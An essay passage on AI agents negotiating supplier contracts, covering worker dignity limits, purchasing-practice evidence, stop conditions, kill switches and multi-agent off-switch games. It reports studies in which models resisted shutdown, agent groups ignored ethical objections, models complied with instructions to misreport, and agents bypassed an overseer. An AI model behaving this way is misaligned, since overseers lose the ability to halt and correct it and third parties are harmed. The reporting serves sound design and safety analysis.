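The UN human rights office's guide to the principles gives an example of contributing to harm that fits the packaging order. A buyer changes its requirements at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or the price, which pushes the supplier to breach labour standards. By that reasoning, the retailer shares responsibility for the one-day notice if its contract makes such notice hard to avoid, even though the packaging maker sets the shifts. The principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them doesn't break international law. But under them, doing good elsewhere does not make up for failing to respect human rights.

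A dignity constraint applies the same idea to a negotiation. It limits how companies may treat people, regardless of what the companies would gain from the deal. There is no established technical measure of "stakeholder dignity", so a company that wants its agent to respect dignity has to say which treatment it rules out.

### Does the word add anything?

The bioethicist Macklin (2003), in *Dignity is a useless concept*, argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. In medicine, she found that appeals to dignity were either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. Her objection applies equally to a supplier code that commits a company to "uphold the dignity of all stakeholders" but doesn't mention work shifts.

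One reply is that autonomy alone permits too much. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respecting people meant only respecting their autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself violate their dignity. The packaging workers may have signed contracts that allow one day's notice because they needed the job. Macklin and her critics disagree about whether such consent settles the matter. She could answer that a choice made under such pressure isn't autonomous, or that "respect for persons" already covers the case.

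In reply, according to BioEdge, the philosopher Linda Barclay argues that medical staff can respect patients' autonomy and still treat them as social inferiors, and that people regularly treated this way are more vulnerable to abuse. Similarly, a supplier might make every decision freely and still get no answer when it asks a large customer for a reason.

*Dignity as recognition respect* describes a narrower sense of dignity, which Suzy Killmister ties to a person's capacity to uphold their own principles. This sense would cover what happens to a shift manager who has to impose one-day notice despite thinking it wrong. But it leaves out infants and others who can't reason about principles, and the paper extends dignity to them. Children can be stakeholders too, for example when they eat from a badly made food box.

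*The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, accepts that dignity is a vague concept but finds that it has protective and social functions that autonomy lacks. It adds that people use "autonomy" just as vaguely. Macklin's demand for precision is still right for a negotiating agent, which needs a specific limit such as a notice period, a minimum rate or a maximum working week. Kant's contrast helps with the separate question of whether a large enough profit could justify breaking that limit.

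### A penalty or a constraint

The flexible contract, X, creates a surplus of $20 per unit. Under an alternative, Y, the retailer fixes its quantities two weeks ahead, so the workers know their shifts in advance. Y creates a surplus of $17 per unit because the retailer needs more spare stock. Suppose the one-day notice under X does $4 of harm per unit to the workers, and Y does none.

One way to include the workers is to subtract a penalty:

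score = surplus − λ × harm

The weight λ is the importance the company gives to a dollar of harm. X scores 20 − 4λ and Y scores 17, so the agent chooses Y only if λ is greater than 0.75. If demand becomes less predictable before Christmas, X might create $30 while Y still creates $17, and the agent would then choose Y only if λ is greater than 3.25.

| Contract | No penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 4 | Dignity constraint |
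|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, surplus $20 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 4 | excluded |
| X, surplus $30 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 14 | excluded |
| Y, surplus $17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | allowed |

With a weight of 1, the agent counts the workers' dollar the same as the companies'. It then protects the workers in an ordinary month but not before Christmas, although the harm to them is the same. A weight of 4 protects them in both cases, but any finite weight fails to protect them if the surplus is large enough. A constraint that requires two weeks' notice excludes X in both cases, and costs the companies $3 per unit in the ordinary month and $13 before Christmas.

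Bader's *The dignity of humanity* argues that the moral importance of humanity is a status, not a value. On that reading, giving people a very high weight misunderstands dignity, because it still puts them into a sum. The status determines whom a principle of action has to take into account before anyone adds up gains.

A constraint also has a practical advantage over a penalty. A penalty depends on an estimate of the harm, and both companies profit from a low estimate. If the agent puts the harm at $2 instead of $4, X scores 18 at a weight of 1 and beats Y even in an ordinary month. The contract states the notice period, so ordinary program code can check it without estimating the harm.

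### When a fixed limit seems unreasonable

Absolute limits can forbid sensible trades. Before Christmas, X creates $13 more than Y. If the companies paid the workers $6 per unit for the inconvenience, the workers would gain $2 after the $4 harm, and the companies would keep $24, still far more than under Y. Some workers, such as students who want irregular hours, might prefer this to two weeks' notice, so a rule meant to protect them would seem to deny them something they want.

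But contract X doesn't pay the workers anything, and the possibility of compensation doesn't help them if the companies keep the money. A more exact constraint might forbid short notice unless the worker freely agrees and gets extra pay, which would allow the better deal and still exclude X. Some laws are similar. Oregon, for example, requires large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to publish schedules 14 days ahead and to pay workers extra for many later changes.

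A constraint that depends on workers' consent may not protect them, since those who fear losing shifts may agree to anything. A company may therefore want a few limits that consent can't remove, such as a minimum rest between shifts.

Risk is harder to handle because every contract carries some chance that somebody will get hurt, and an agent that refused all such risks could never agree to a contract. Basing the constraint on what the contract says, rather than on what might happen later, avoids this problem. However, an agent may then satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a supplier could publish shifts two weeks ahead to meet a notice requirement, then change the start times on the day.

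Fixed limits can also hurt the people they are meant to help. If the supplier can't offer two weeks' notice and the retailer buys elsewhere, the supplier's workers may lose their jobs. Under the UN principles, a company should first use its influence over a supplier, and should consider the effect on human rights before it ends the relationship. A retailer could offer a higher price or a longer contract in return for better notice. If it is willing to pay $3 per unit to keep this limit, the mandate should authorize its agent to offer that money. Otherwise the agent will treat the supplier's refusal as a reason to leave.

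Finally, one day's notice seems acceptable in an emergency, such as when a flood destroys the packaging for a hospital's medicines and it has to be replaced. Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints accept that these constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. This concedes part of the objection, since it amounts to giving the constraints a very high but finite weight. The company can still have its agent pause and ask a person, so that an agent with something to gain doesn't make the decision.

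Most companies would probably do best with a short list of absolute limits for severe and easily recognised harms, and penalties for other harms. Dozens of absolute limits would eventually conflict and leave no permissible deal.

### What buyers' terms do to workers

The evidence that purchasing terms affect working conditions is about human buyers. In 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and the Ethical Trading Initiatives of Denmark, Norway and the UK jointly surveyed suppliers. *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains*, by Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro, reports answers from 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, which together employed nearly 1.5 million workers.

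In the previous year, 39% of the suppliers had accepted orders for less than the cost of production. Most of these said they wanted to secure future orders, and about a third cited pressure from customers. A supplier that hopes for later orders can rationally accept a loss on this one, although bargaining theory assumes that it refuses any price that leaves it worse off. An agent therefore can't infer from a supplier's acceptance that the price covers its wages. Of all the suppliers, 29% said that prices below cost would make it difficult to pay their workers.

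Only 17% of suppliers said that more than nine in ten of their orders came with enough lead time, the period between order and delivery. Lead times were among the shortest in textiles, glass and paper products, the industry that makes cardboard boxes. When lead times were too short, 59% of suppliers used more overtime. Suppliers also reported that only a quarter of their customers were willing to pay more after the minimum wage rose. An agent with a fixed ceiling of $91 would refuse too, unless its mandate made an exception for documented wage increases.

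The survey also compared wages between suppliers, taking into account their size, their industry and how developed their country was:

| Circumstances of the supplier | Difference in hourly wages |
|---|---|
| Buyer gives very inaccurate technical specifications | 22% lower |
| Supplier depends on one customer | 20% lower |
| Buyer imposes prices below production cost | 11% lower |
| Buyer agrees to cover at least production costs | 10% higher |
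| Company has its own collective agreement | 11% higher |
| Company has a trade union and a workers' committee | 16% higher |

These associations may not be causal. For example, a badly run factory might pay low wages and also attract careless customers. The survey went to 41,387 suppliers and about 3.5% replied. Suppliers with complaints about buyers may have been more willing to answer. Managers, not workers, filled in the questionnaire. *Purchasing practices and factory level noncompliances* (2023) notes that the consequences for workers have been studied less than those for supplier companies.

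Codes of conduct did not remove the pressure. Over 90% of suppliers had customers who expected them to follow a code, but about half of these suppliers got no help doing so, and only 9% got financial assistance. *Beyond Bangladesh*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that buyers do too little and that their practices push production towards subcontractors. A retailer's code may promise decent hours while its agent negotiates a delivery date that makes those hours impossible.

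A short deadline has the same effect on a factory whether a person or an agent negotiated it, so this part of the evidence should also apply to agents. The survey doesn't show whether agents would demand shorter deadlines than people do. Agents could improve some contracts. Only 45% of suppliers said their written contracts usually stated who pays when an order changes, and 41% said the contracts set minimum working conditions. An agent could include both clauses in every contract with almost no extra work if its mandate required them.

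### Asking for the result without asking how

Delegation may also make it easier for managers to cause harm. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program that reported for them.

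| How participants decided what to report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They gave the program a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that people feel morally uneasy about cheating, and less so when they can give a vague instruction. A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to write "report a six when I roll a two". Similarly, a manager who would never order a supplier to cancel shifts at a day's notice may tell an agent to get the lowest price and the most flexible delivery, which could have the same result.

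The 15% figure probably makes the dial look somewhat worse than it is. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so a participant who chose one setting away from it was counted as partially cheating. The main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead. A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same rates.

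Companies usually instruct language models in words, and the results were less alarming when participants did the same. By their own account, about a quarter of participants asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, and the difference was small in a second task. A mandate written in words may therefore resemble the rules or the dial, depending on how it describes the goal.

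The agents' responses differed much more. When told to be completely dishonest about the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In the second task, participants had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from people outside the experiment. The models complied less often, but still about 60% of the time. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. A company that replaces a human buyer with an AI agent may therefore lose someone who would have refused to cheat.

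Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's instructions, worked best. This suggests that a retailer should write "no contract that requires less than two weeks' notice of shifts" in its agent's mandate instead of "treat workers with dignity". The retailer shouldn't rely on that sentence alone, since a written ban did almost nothing to stop agents from dividing markets in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment.

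All four models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. But the participants' choices with the rules and the dial did not depend on a language model, so newer ones wouldn't change those results.

### When several agents share the work

A retailer may also divide the work of one purchase among several agents. One forecasts demand, another compares suppliers and a third negotiates. The forecasting agent reports that flexible quantities would save $3 per unit, and the negotiating agent obtains them. Neither was assigned to consider the effect on workers' shifts.

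In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether dividing work has this effect. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents with different roles and a common goal. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals, for example to increase a bank's profits or reduce a company's workforce. Each of these tasks was modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the other two, the agents wrote software that recommended news articles or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

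A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals counted as ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also preferred the single agents' proposals, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

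The records of the agents' work suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent split up a task, it often left ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue did not. Second, concerns did not spread, because agents working on the proposal ignored emails from agents that objected and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the agent reviewing it approved, although the reviewer had written a more balanced method itself.

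Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that measured and unmeasured tasks should go to different employees, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other. For a retailer, that would mean one agent for price and another for working conditions. But Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the second agent will achieve little if the first can ignore it, so it would need the power to block a contract.

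A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups scored lower on ethics than single agents by:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The gap therefore doesn't appear in every group of agents, but a company still can't assume that a group will behave as well as its members did in separate tests.

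The agents in this study worked for the same organisation, whereas a retailer's and a supplier's agents work for different companies, and each company can inspect only its own. Tests of such mixed groups are rare. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found almost no multi-agent tests in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The main exception was Vending-Bench Arena, where some models made more money by refusing to refund customers.

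### Small suppliers facing a machine

A small supplier is a party to the deal, but it may have little more say than the people outside it. In the ILO survey, 24% of suppliers sold more than half of their output to their largest customer. If that customer's agent insists on $82, the supplier can't easily sell elsewhere.

In Rubinstein's model, a supplier that urgently needs the order gets a lower price, and an agent skilled at finding good trades can detect that urgency. If the retailer's agent offers a choice between its usual terms and $86 with payment tomorrow, and the supplier takes the $86, the agent has learned that the supplier is short of cash. It could use this to arrange early payment that helps both sides, or to press for a lower price on every later order. A human buyer could do the same, but not with thousands of suppliers at once.

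Bargaining with a machine isn't in itself an insult. Most of the Walmart suppliers surveyed liked being able to make a counteroffer, and software doesn't lose its temper or favour a friend's firm. Barclay's argument about social inferiors suggests that the problem arises if the retailer's large suppliers can reach a manager and its small ones can reach only a chatbot. The small ones then have no way to explain that a mill has burned down or that the chatbot has misread a contract. Another 20 rounds also take the retailer almost no time, but may take the owner of a small firm an evening.

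A dignity constraint for small suppliers could therefore be fairly modest, requiring the agent to say that it is a machine, give a reason when it refuses and pass on requests to speak to a person. A rule against prices below the supplier's costs would be more ambitious and harder to enforce, because the retailer doesn't know those costs and the supplier has a reason to exaggerate them.

### Pay negotiated by agents

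When agents negotiate pay, the person affected may have an agent too. Vaccaro and colleagues' competition included a job contract, but no one was paid the salary. A real worker with a weak agent would have to live on the salary it negotiated and, as Project Deal suggests, might not notice the loss. That experiment involved used household goods, so its price gap can't be applied to salaries. But even a 2% difference on a salary of $40,000 is $800 a year, and later raises often build on the starting salary.

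Two people who do the same job equally well could then earn different amounts because one could afford a better model. Negotiation already produces such differences, but courts don't always accept them. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2023 that an employer could not justify paying a woman less than a male colleague for the same work by arguing that he had negotiated better. An employer that lets agents set salaries would have trouble defending a pay gap between women and men by arguing that the men had better models.

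The theory of bargaining treats a wage like any other price, so if an employer would pay up to $16 an hour and a worker with no savings would accept $9, an agent that gets the worker for $9.50 has done its job well. If the company sets a floor of $13 because nobody can live decently in the area on less, the bargaining zone shrinks to $13 to $16. The floor costs the worker nothing here. If the job were worth only $12 to the employer, the same floor would prevent the hire, which is the main economic argument against setting it too high.

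A worker may also have no agent. If an employer's software bargains with applicants one by one, it learns from thousands of conversations what people in need will accept, while each applicant knows only their own conversation. A collective agreement reduces this advantage because it settles pay for everyone at once. In the ILO survey, wages were 11% higher at companies with such an agreement, though the survey can't show that the agreement caused the difference.

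### What nobody has measured

No published study has examined how a contract negotiated by two companies' agents affects the people who carry it out. Negotiation experiments record prices, surplus and the share of talks that end in a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured the impression that one agent left on the other. It is therefore unknown whether agents agree to shorter notice, longer hours or lower subcontractor rates more often than human negotiators would.

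The closest experiment is Anthropic's book exchange, where the ruthless agents did barely better than those that also looked after the other participants. This suggests that agents can consider others without doing much worse. But everyone in that exchange had an agent acting for them, and the most anyone could lose was a book they wanted.

Researchers could easily run a first test by having two agents negotiate the packaging order with shift notice as one of the terms, and giving neither agent any points for it. They could count how often the agents trade the notice away, compare this with human negotiators, and repeat the test with a general appeal to dignity, with a written limit, and with a limit enforced by code. Finding out what happens to real workers would take longer. A retailer could introduce agents for some of its suppliers first and compare overtime, late shift changes and staff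 turnover between the two groups, provided that it surveys the workers and not only their managers.

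## When an agent must walk away, pause or ask a person

A retailer that has decided to refuse contracts with one-day shift notice still needs a way to stop its agent from accepting one. A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes an agent accept, walk away, pause or hand the decision to a person. Each rule has a trigger, such as a price or a date, and the company must decide whether the agent, separate software or a person checks for it.

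### Limits that a program can check

To enforce a price limit, a program only needs to block any offer above it. To enforce a budget, it must also add up the offers in all open negotiations, because three offers of $40,000 would exceed a budget of $100,000 if all were accepted. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026), from a software industry group, describes a prototype that works this way. A retailer's agent needs 100 tents and may pay up to $94 each. It accepts offers within its mandate and refers the rest to a person.

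An agent needs a clock to meet a deadline, and a language model doesn't have one. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used up the time a person would take to say it. When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, 4% of negotiations ended in a deal. When they also saw the remaining time at every turn, 32% did. When the limit was five to nine messages instead, at least 98% did. The agents could evidently negotiate, but they ran out of time. A company should therefore have software track the time and return to the best open offer before the deadline.

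A limit on rounds is simpler and guarantees that the negotiation ends even if the agents never agree. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) makes this point about its own system of cooperating agents.

Lack of progress is harder to define. Suppose the retailer's agent walks away whenever the supplier's price falls by less than 50 cents in three rounds. A supplier's agent that concedes late, with β = 0.2, lowers its price from $98 by only 56 cents in the first five of ten rounds. The retailer's agent would leave, although two agents that both concede this late would have agreed on about $90.60 a few rounds later. It would do better to ask for a final offer before leaving.

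### Triggers that take judgement

A program can search messages for a competitor's name or price, but it would probably miss a remark that "another large customer" isn't discounting its gift sets, so a second language model should read incoming messages too. If that model finds a competitor's plans, the company should pause the negotiation and alert its lawyers. If they allow the negotiation to continue, the company should start a fresh copy of the agent that has never seen the message, because the original may already have used the plans and deleting the message would not undo that.

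The second model can also look for manipulation, such as an instruction that claims to come from the retailer's own staff. It should have no power to make offers, so that a message that fools it can't commit the company to one. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) uses a similar division of work for a different purpose. Its "stopping agent" follows a salesperson's conversation and decides when to end it, but never talks to the customer.

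A program that reads the notice period in the contract may not be enough to check a dignity constraint. If the supplier's agent mentions in passing that the night shift will have to stay until noon, the second model can flag the remark, but a person should decide what to do.

### Orders from the principal

The retailer may also order its agent to stop, for example because a warehouse has burned down. A message may not be enough to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

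Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one harmless task. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. But a retailer doesn't need to know how obedient its model is, because it can have a program withdraw the agent's access to messages, orders and payments whatever the model does.

### Accept $92 or try for $88

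Most decisions to stop involve no emergency. Suppose the supplier's agent offers $92. Another round may bring $88, but if it doesn't, the $92 offer is gone and the retailer has to buy from its alternative supplier at $100. Let *q* be the probability of getting $88. Continuing costs 88*q* + 100(1 − *q*) on average, so it pays only if

100 − 12*q* < 92

which means that *q* must exceed 2/3. At 50%, the expected price is $94, and the agent should accept the $92.

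More generally, continuing pays if *q* is greater than

(fallback price − current offer) / (fallback price − hoped-for price)

A better alternative makes it safer to hold out. If the alternative supplier charged $95 instead of $100, the threshold would drop to 3/7, or 43%.

The threshold also depends on whether the $92 offer remains available after a refusal. If there is an even chance that it does, *q* needs to exceed only 50%. If the chance is 90%, 17% is enough. Asking how long an offer stays open may therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of *q*.

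That estimate should come from records of similar negotiations where possible. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep estimating their opponent's price limit, urgency and attitude. Over ten rounds, the leading models' estimates did not improve, and some got worse.

Choosing between taking an offer and waiting for a better one is an optimal stopping problem. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a deadline "cliff", meaning that both sides get nothing if they miss the deadline. Its trained agents sometimes accepted too early, even when waiting carried no penalty. Missing the deadline would hurt the retailer less, since it can still buy boxes for $100. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) describes how an agent can use such a fallback to plan a whole sequence of offers in advance.

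An agent negotiating with several suppliers also needs a rule for when it may accept an offer. In MACH Alliance's prototype, the agent accepts nothing until every supplier has given a final answer. In the standard run, this let it choose a tent at $91.68 over one at $92.24. Without the rule, the fastest supplier would have won the order, and no error would have appeared in the records.

### Why a hard limit stays outside the calculation

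Suppose the supplier's agent now offers $84 in return for permission to give its workers one day's notice. The retailer would gain $16 per unit instead of $8. An agent that treats notice as one more term to price may well accept. If it refuses, the supplier can keep improving its offer until it accepts.

The supplier can also influence the estimates used in the calculation. If the supplier's agent hints that $88 is close, the retailer's agent may raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 and keep bargaining past the last date for ordering elsewhere. If the deadline were only another input to the calculation, the retailer's agent would push it back in response to the same hint.

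The company should instead remove forbidden contracts first and let the agent compare only what remains. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a similar priority into the agent's own goals. Deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects all rank above the task reward. Finite weights can enforce this ranking because the task reward has an upper bound. In the packaging order, if no deal can earn the agent credit for more than $20 per unit, a penalty of $21 outweighs any possible gain. But the agent still has to recognise a breach, and a separate program that reads the contract is easier to inspect.

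A hard limit binds the agent, but in an emergency a manager can still make an exception and take responsibility for it.

### Stopping too late and stopping too often

An agent that fails to stop when it should ends up with a bad contract, while one that stops needlessly loses a good one. The second error is harder to notice because nobody sees the deal that would have followed. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), which studies agents from different organisations, counts the two errors separately. It never counts running out of turns as a success, even if no acceptable deal existed, because the agent has to recognise the impasse and say so.

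Zhang and colleagues ran 1,800 negotiations with each of 13 models against a scripted opponent. In a third of these, no price suited both sides. Twelve models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and only one of the twelve agreed to a price when it should have walked away, in 0.17% of cases. This is much better evidence than earlier experiments offered that recent models can refuse a bad price. The thirteenth, GPT-4o-mini, never accepted a bad price but closed only 52% of the possible deals. A simple program that moved 30% of the way to its limit with each offer earned about twice as much.

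In a second test, agents had to work out their profit from resale prices and costs. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations, and 32.6% of its completed deals lost money. Some of the walk-aways were correct, since not every scenario allowed a profit, but GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling such an agent to walk away less often would probably lead to more bad deals, unless a program also checked the profit.

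Tight round limits can also end negotiations needlessly. In Liang and Xu's study, flagship models seem to have used their extra rounds to search for better contracts. A two-round limit would have ended many of those searches early.

Escalation also takes up people's time. MACH Alliance's prototype requires a person to approve payments above $9,100, and between 53% and 64% of runs with model-driven agents stopped for this reason. The group deliberately set an awkward threshold, but a real company could do so by accident. With 1,000 purchases a month and ten minutes per review, a 60% escalation rate would require 100 hours of review each month. A manager with that workload may approve everything without reading it.

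The company can compare the cost of a review with what it saves. Suppose a review costs $15 in staff time, 5% of the flagged orders contain a mistake, and a mistake costs $500 on average. A careful reviewer who catches every mistake saves an average of $25 per order, which is more than the review costs, but a tired one who catches half of them saves only $12.50. *The Oversight Game* (2025) likewise treats escalation as a question of when to use limited human attention. This comparison suits ordinary purchasing errors, but a company shouldn't use it to decide whether a breach of a dignity constraint deserves attention.

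For each escalation, the company should name a person and a substitute, and give them the current offer, the rule that stopped the agent, the alternatives and the time left. It also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Usually there should be no deal, because if silence counted as approval, an agent could get approval by asking when nobody was available.

### What a partner can do with a known limit

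*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains that the side making the final offer before a deadline can take almost the whole surplus. If the supplier's agent makes the last offer, in round 10, it can demand $99.99, and the retailer's agent should accept because the alternative costs $100. Both agents can foresee this in round 9. If one round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the supplier expects to gain the equivalent of about $18 by waiting, so it will reject any price below about $98.

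The simulated negotiators in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) concede as time runs out. If a retailer's agent does the same, a supplier's agent that knows the deadline can wait for those concessions, even if it doesn't know what the last offer will be.

The retailer can keep its deadline secret or insist on making the last offer, but a better alternative helps more. If the retailer has a firm quote of $91 from another maker, the supplier's last offer can't exceed $91. In MACH Alliance's early runs, the buyer had no competing quote to use and paid $91.88 on average, including the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs.

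If the retailer's agent always pauses above $94, a supplier can work out that limit by watching when it pauses. The agent should give no reason for pausing, and should sometimes pause at lower prices too. MACH Alliance also blocks any release of its software if a test finds a private figure in an outgoing message. The test has to compare numbers rather than text, because the model once wrote a figure as "9.168k" and once in full-width characters.

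A supplier can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting an order. If it knows that a manager reviews orders above $9,100, its agent can propose two orders for half the quantity each, so the threshold should apply to the combined value of all recent orders from the same supplier. A supplier that regrets a low offer could deliberately trigger a stop, for example by sending text that looks like manipulation. A pause therefore shouldn't automatically release the supplier from its offer.

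### When each company can halt only its own agent

In the MACH Alliance's prototype, the retailer has a kill switch that ends all live negotiations and cancels permission to pay for any deal that hasn't closed. The switch doesn't affect the suppliers' agents, which may keep accepting offers, reserving materials and scheduling shifts.

Suppose the retailer's agent offers $88 at 9:58, the retailer halts its agent at 10:00, and the supplier's agent accepts at 10:03. Contract law determines whether there is a deal. The companies can avoid much of the dispute by agreeing beforehand on three things.

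A halt should trigger a signed notice to the other agent and to a named person, listing the affected negotiations and the time of the halt. If the notice goes only to an agent, the supplier's staff might not read it until production has started.

Second, every offer should state when it expires and what happens to it if either agent pauses. One workable rule is that offers to a paused agent stay open until their normal expiry, while the paused agent's own offers lapse once the other side receives notice of the pause. The other side could still accept an offer from the retailer's agent between 10:00 and the notice's arrival, so the retailer's agent should keep its offers short-lived.

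Third, the companies need a plan for orders already under way. Software engineers give each step of a long transaction a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment, and run these in reverse order when something fails. A physical order can't always go backwards. Suppose the retailer cancels 1,000 units at $91 after the supplier has finished 400, bought board for another 300 with the retailer's logo on it, and scheduled its workers. The board cost $25 per unit, and nobody else can use it. A fair plan might look like this:

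| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retailer's advance payment | $50,000 |
| 400 finished units, which the retailer takes | −$36,400 |
| Printed board for 300 units | −$7,500 |
| Wages for cancelled shifts | −$2,100 |
| Supplier refunds | $4,000 |

The wages belong in the plan because an abrupt cancellation can harm the workers in the same way as one-day notice. A retailer that protects workers in its contracts but not in its emergency stops still exposes them to that harm.

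To apply the plan, both companies need to know how far the order had got. MACH Alliance has each side keep its own signed log, which records every walk-away and timeout and makes later edits to the log obvious.

### Agents that would each have waited

Even if both companies use careful agents, one or both agents may not wait for their managers. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, explains why an uncertain agent may prefer to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or switch it off. The agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Waiting is at least as good as acting if the person judges well, because that person would allow a good action and block a bad one.

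*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this reasoning can fail with two agents. In its example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, overseen by the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly, and would approve a single campaign worth 1 about 73% of the time.

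If the other agent is off, waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48, so each agent would wait. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. The table gives what each agent expects to gain, the first agent's figure first:

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore does better by acting, which gets it 0.41, than by waiting, which gets it 0.39. Once it acts, the second agent also does better by acting, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both bypass the manager, although each would have waited if it were the only agent.

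The problem disappears when the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, but an extra gain from acting together can easily bring it back. For example, an agent that waits whenever it expects a gain of 0.50 or less will wait if it expects 0.40 from acting alone. If acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15, it expects 0.55 and no longer waits.

The result assumes that there is one overseer, that everyone receives the same actual payoff, and that the agents choose at the same moment without communicating. These assumptions don't fit two companies well. In the advertising example, each agent also initially prefers waiting by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues prove that collective failure is possible, but they don't show how often it happens. They expect separate principals to make the problem worse.

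An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two principals, two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Here the payoffs are invented, and each system again prefers to wait if the other is off:

| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

When both systems wait, or both act, neither gains by switching alone. If the other system waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 2 + 4*p* and acting is worth 3 + *p*. A system should therefore wait if *p* is at least 1/3, which requires only modest trust in the other system.

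Two retailers whose agents want a packaging maker's last free production slot could face a similar race. Each agent should ask a manager before paying more than $95, but the one that asks may lose the slot. The supplier could remove this pressure by holding the slot until both managers have answered. Each retailer can also use a program that controls the ordering system to block orders above $95 without approval. Its agent then can't override the limit, whereas an agent in the model can always override the off switch.

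The earlier model in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) suggests that whether agents ask a person for help also depends on how well they expect that person to decide. Agents typically asked more often when they were less certain which game they were playing, but never asked if they expected the person always to choose the worse option. Companies that want agents to ask for help therefore need reviewers who decide well.

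No experiment has tested the off-switch result with negotiating language models. Anderson cites the result when discussing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents gave their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Those agents were imitating their peers rather than acting from fear of losing a race, but imitation could also defeat a stop condition that works for a single agent.

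### What stock exchanges have learned

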